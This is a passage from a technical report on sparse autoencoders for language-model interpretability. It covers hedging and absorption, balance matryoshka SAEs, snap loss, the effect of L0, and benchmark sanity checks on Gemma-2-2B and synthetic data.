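Here âₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, and Sₘ is the sparsity penalty on those latents.

Suppose the "cities in the USA" latent is in the smallest group and the "New York" latent is only in a larger one. When a sentence mentions New York, the smallest group must reconstruct the activation without the "New York" latent, so the error is large if the "cities in the USA" latent doesn't fire. This discourages absorption, as long as the two latents are in different groups.

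But the smallest group is in effect an SAE with 128 latents, and hedging is severe at that width. New York has no latent in that group, so the general latent picks up some of the New York feature. The same happened in a toy model with three parent features, each with three children. The three latents in the smallest group tracked the parents but also contained components of the children.

### Balancing the two errors

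Since hedging and absorption push the parent latent's encoder in opposite directions, Chanin and colleagues proposed to make them cancel by giving each group's loss its own weight β:

loss = Σₘ βₘ ( ‖a − âₘ‖² + λ Sₘ )

This is called a balance matryoshka SAE. It is an ordinary matryoshka SAE if every β is 1, and an ordinary SAE if β is 0 for every group except the largest. Between these settings, the smaller groups increase the child's share of the parent's encoder, while the full SAE reduces it.

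The cancellation applies only to the encoder, because absorption leaves the parent latent's decoder correct. A lower β can still reduce hedging in the decoder, because the full SAE has a latent for the child feature and pulls the parent latent's decoder back toward the parent feature alone.

The researchers tested the idea on a parent feature present in 25% of inputs and three child features, each present in 15% of the inputs that contained the parent. The SAE had four latents, with only the first in the inner group. The parent's latent showed absorption at β = 0 and hedging at a very large β. At β = 0.25, the SAE was nearly perfect.

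These runs started from the correct solution, so they show that a good β keeps an SAE close to that solution, but not that training would reach it from a random start.

Real child features are also unlikely to be equally common. When the researchers changed the three children's probabilities to 2%, 20% and 50%, no single β worked for all of them. At the best value, about 0.17, the parent's latent still hedged slightly toward the most common child, and there was still slight absorption for the rarest. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a child that accompanies its parent more often leaks more strongly into the parent's latent. The researchers suggest learning a separate weight for each latent but leave that to future work.

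They also trained balance matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with groups of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The largest group had a weight of 1, and each smaller group's weight was the next larger group's weight times a fixed multiplier. With a multiplier of 0.75, the weights from smallest to largest group are about 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. The smallest group then has about 10% of the total weight, compared with 20% in an ordinary matryoshka SAE.

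The researchers trained ten SAEs with different random seeds for each multiplier and scored them mostly with SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests:

| Measure | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether a single latent can detect a concept | Best near 0.75 |
| Feature splitting | Whether one concept is spread over several latents | Best near 0.75 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether switching off a few latents harms the detection of one class and spares the others | Best near 0.75 |
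| Absorption | Whether the main latent for a first letter misses words that contain it | Still good at 0.75 |
| Spurious concept removal (SCR) | Whether switching off a few latents removes an unwanted cue, such as gender from a classifier of professions | Better at higher multipliers |

TPP and SCR disagree, although both should measure how well latents separate concepts, and the researchers said they did not fully understand why. None of the five measures isolates hedging. The results support 0.75 as a good setting for an SAE of this kind, but they don't show that the gain came from hedging and absorption canceling each other out.

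### Snap loss

Since squared error causes hedging, another approach is to change the error. The paper that named hedging proposes snap loss, which starts training with the squared error ‖a − â‖² and later switches to the unsquared error ‖a − â‖, removing the extra penalty that squaring puts on large misses.

In the earlier worked example, the hedged latent had the lower squared loss, but the pure latent has the lower unsquared loss:

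| Input | Probability | Unsquared error, pure latent | Unsquared error, hedged latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 0.3 | 0 | 0.290 |
| Parent and child | 0.1 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Average loss | | 0.100 | 0.154 |

In general, for a latent at an angle θ between 0° and 45° from the parent, the unsquared loss is

p sin θ + q (cos θ − sin θ)

where p is again the probability of the parent alone and q that of the parent with its child. For a small angle, this is about q + (p − q)θ. Any small amount of mixing therefore raises the loss as long as the parent appears alone more often than with the child. Under squared error, a small enough amount always lowered it.

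Training begins with squared error because it has a single minimum in this example, usually fairly close to the correct latent. Unsquared error can have another minimum at an even mixture of parent and child. This report's own derivation from the formula shows when switching to unsquared error succeeds. If training follows the slope of the unsquared loss from the squared-error optimum, it reaches the pure latent only when q is less than two-thirds of p, meaning the child accompanies the parent less than 40% of the time. Above 40%, the latent moves to the even mixture.

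In the simplest experiments, with one latent and two features, snap loss recovered the main feature exactly for hierarchical, correlated and anti-correlated pairs. It also set the decoder bias to zero, which makes sense because the constant that minimizes unsquared error is the median rather than the mean, and the median is zero for a feature present less than half the time.

Snap loss showed limits in two harder toy models. In one, with 20 features and five latents, it gave much cleaner latents than squared error when the 15 features without latents were each present about 10% of the time, but it no longer prevented hedging when that frequency rose to 15%.

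The other setup had one parent feature and 14 child features, and the parent appeared only when at least one child did. The single latent mixed in all 14 children. A pure latent never reconstructs an input perfectly in this setup, so the sharp minimum at the pure latent disappears. Many parent features in language may be like this. For example, a noun is always some particular noun, even if no single noun is common.

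On Gemma-2-2B, using snap loss instead of squared error made no visible difference to the trade-off between L0 and reconstruction or to SAEBench scores. The researchers compared the two losses in ordinary and matryoshka SAEs, with five seeds per setting in the benchmark tests. They concluded that hedging in language models is probably either too strong for snap loss to fix or too weak to notice. The benchmarks may also be too noisy to show a modest improvement.

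### Letting more latents fire

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, August 2025) found that too low an L0 can cause hedging even when every feature has a latent. If the L0 limit keeps a feature's latent from firing on an input, the feature is effectively without a latent on that input, and other latents can reduce the reconstruction error by including some of the feature.

The smallest example had five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so two were present on average. Four of them were correlated with the fifth but not with one another. An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, training moved the SAE away from the correct solution even though it started there. The latents for the four features each gained a component of the fifth, with the same sign as the correlation, but no component of the other three.

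A larger toy model had 50 features, 50 latents and a true L0 of 11:

- At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every feature.
- At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, and those for the most common features were particularly bad.
- At an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents remained correct.

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73. An SAE built from the true features, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Training therefore strongly favored the wrong latents.

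This undermines a common way to compare SAEs. Researchers often plot reconstruction quality against L0 and prefer the SAE that reconstructs better at the same L0. If L0 is too low, they would reject a perfect SAE. At an L0 of 1 or 2 in this toy model, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct SAE, although their latents barely resembled the true features.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso devised a measure to help choose a suitable L0. They project a batch of activations onto every decoder direction, sort the results from largest to smallest, and take the value at a chosen rank, usually about halfway down the list. Most latents should be unrelated to any given input, so this value should be close to zero if latents are pure. Mixed latents overlap with many more inputs, which raises the value. In the 50-feature toy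 model, the measure was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the measure rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing performance also peaked at an L0 near 200. The measure agreed better with 16-latent probes than with single-latent probes, so it is a weaker guide for interpreting individual latents. It also didn't always have a clear minimum. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, it stayed nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values.

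Most of the openly available SAEs that the researchers checked had an L0 below 100. But raising L0 makes more latents fire on each token, which leaves more to interpret, and in *SynthSAEBench* a higher L0 meant fewer misses but more false alarms. There may also be no single correct L0. In a BatchTopK SAE, some latents seemed purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate firing threshold for each latent, performed better at a high L0.

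The starting L0 also matters. In the toy model, an SAE recovered when L0 started too high and decreased to 11, but did not fully recover when L0 started too low and increased. Training an existing SAE further at a higher L0 may therefore fail to repair it.

These results probably do not contradict Chanin and colleagues' finding that L0 had only a minor effect on hedging degree compared with width. Hedging degree is measured by adding latents without raising L0, which does not fix a shortage of active latents, so the metric probably misses most of the mixing that a low L0 causes.

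A low L0 may also have affected the tests of the other remedies. The balance matryoshka SAEs had an L0 of 40, and the benchmark tests of snap loss used values from 20 to 80. If the right L0 is near 200, all of these SAEs would have mixed features together, whichever loss function they were trained with.

### Which SAEs recover known features?

Artificial data allow a more direct comparison between types of SAE. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five types. Matryoshka SAEs matched and detected the true features best, though they reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one after another, reconstructed best but had poor latents.

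Matryoshka SAEs did best, which is surprising if hedging is so severe in their small groups. One possible reason is that absorption did more damage than hedging in these data, where about two-thirds of the features belonged to hierarchies. The data also suited the matryoshka design, because the hierarchies had 128 top-level parents and the smallest group had 128 latents. Matryoshka SAEs still did best on a version with a deeper hierarchy, but that version also had 128 top-level parents.

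Matryoshka SAEs were also the only type whose reconstruction did not improve as the random correlations grew stronger. The researchers attributed this to latents that had almost stopped firing. Hierarchy and overlap between features probably explain why stronger correlations reduced detection only slightly.

A different test on the same data reversed the ranking. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how closely the nearest latent matched each true feature, where 1 is a perfect match:

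| SAE type | Average match, L0 of 20 | Average match, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

TopK SAEs, which activate the same number of latents on every input, were not among the five types in the other test, but their absence doesn't explain why matryoshka SAEs fell from first to last. The two teams also used different training settings and different measures. An average over true features is lower for every feature an SAE misses, while an average over latents mainly reflects the quality of the latents it has. The evidence so far doesn't show that any one type is best at recovering features.

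Korznikov and colleagues also found that SAEs recovered features poorly when the features were uncorrelated. They generated 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct L0. JumpReLU, BatchTopK and matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. Neither a shortage of latents nor correlation can explain these results, so an SAE can fail badly even when hedging should not occur.

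### Can benchmarks detect an improvement?

On language models, researchers have to rely on indirect benchmarks. To test how much these benchmarks depend on what an SAE has learned, Korznikov and colleagues kept parts of the SAE random. They trained one version with a frozen random encoder, another with a frozen random decoder, and a third, "soft-frozen" version in which each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

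For BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160, the scores were:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others. No single random baseline matched trained SAEs on every measure, so the researchers' conclusion that the baselines "match" them is too strong. Across models, layers and SAE types, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

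Even so, these drastic changes produced only small gaps. Replacing the whole encoder with random directions lowered probing accuracy by only about 0.08, where guessing would score 0.5. Removing a modest hedged component from a latent is a much subtler change, and its effect could easily fail to show up in these benchmarks. The lack of a visible gain from snap loss is therefore weak evidence that it failed, and a small gain from balancing is weak evidence that the latents became purer.

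Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the frozen versions alongside any new type of SAE and comparing the gaps on each measure. For a balance matryoshka SAE, this would show how large the gain from a multiplier of 0.75 is compared with the gain from learning the directions at all. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU.
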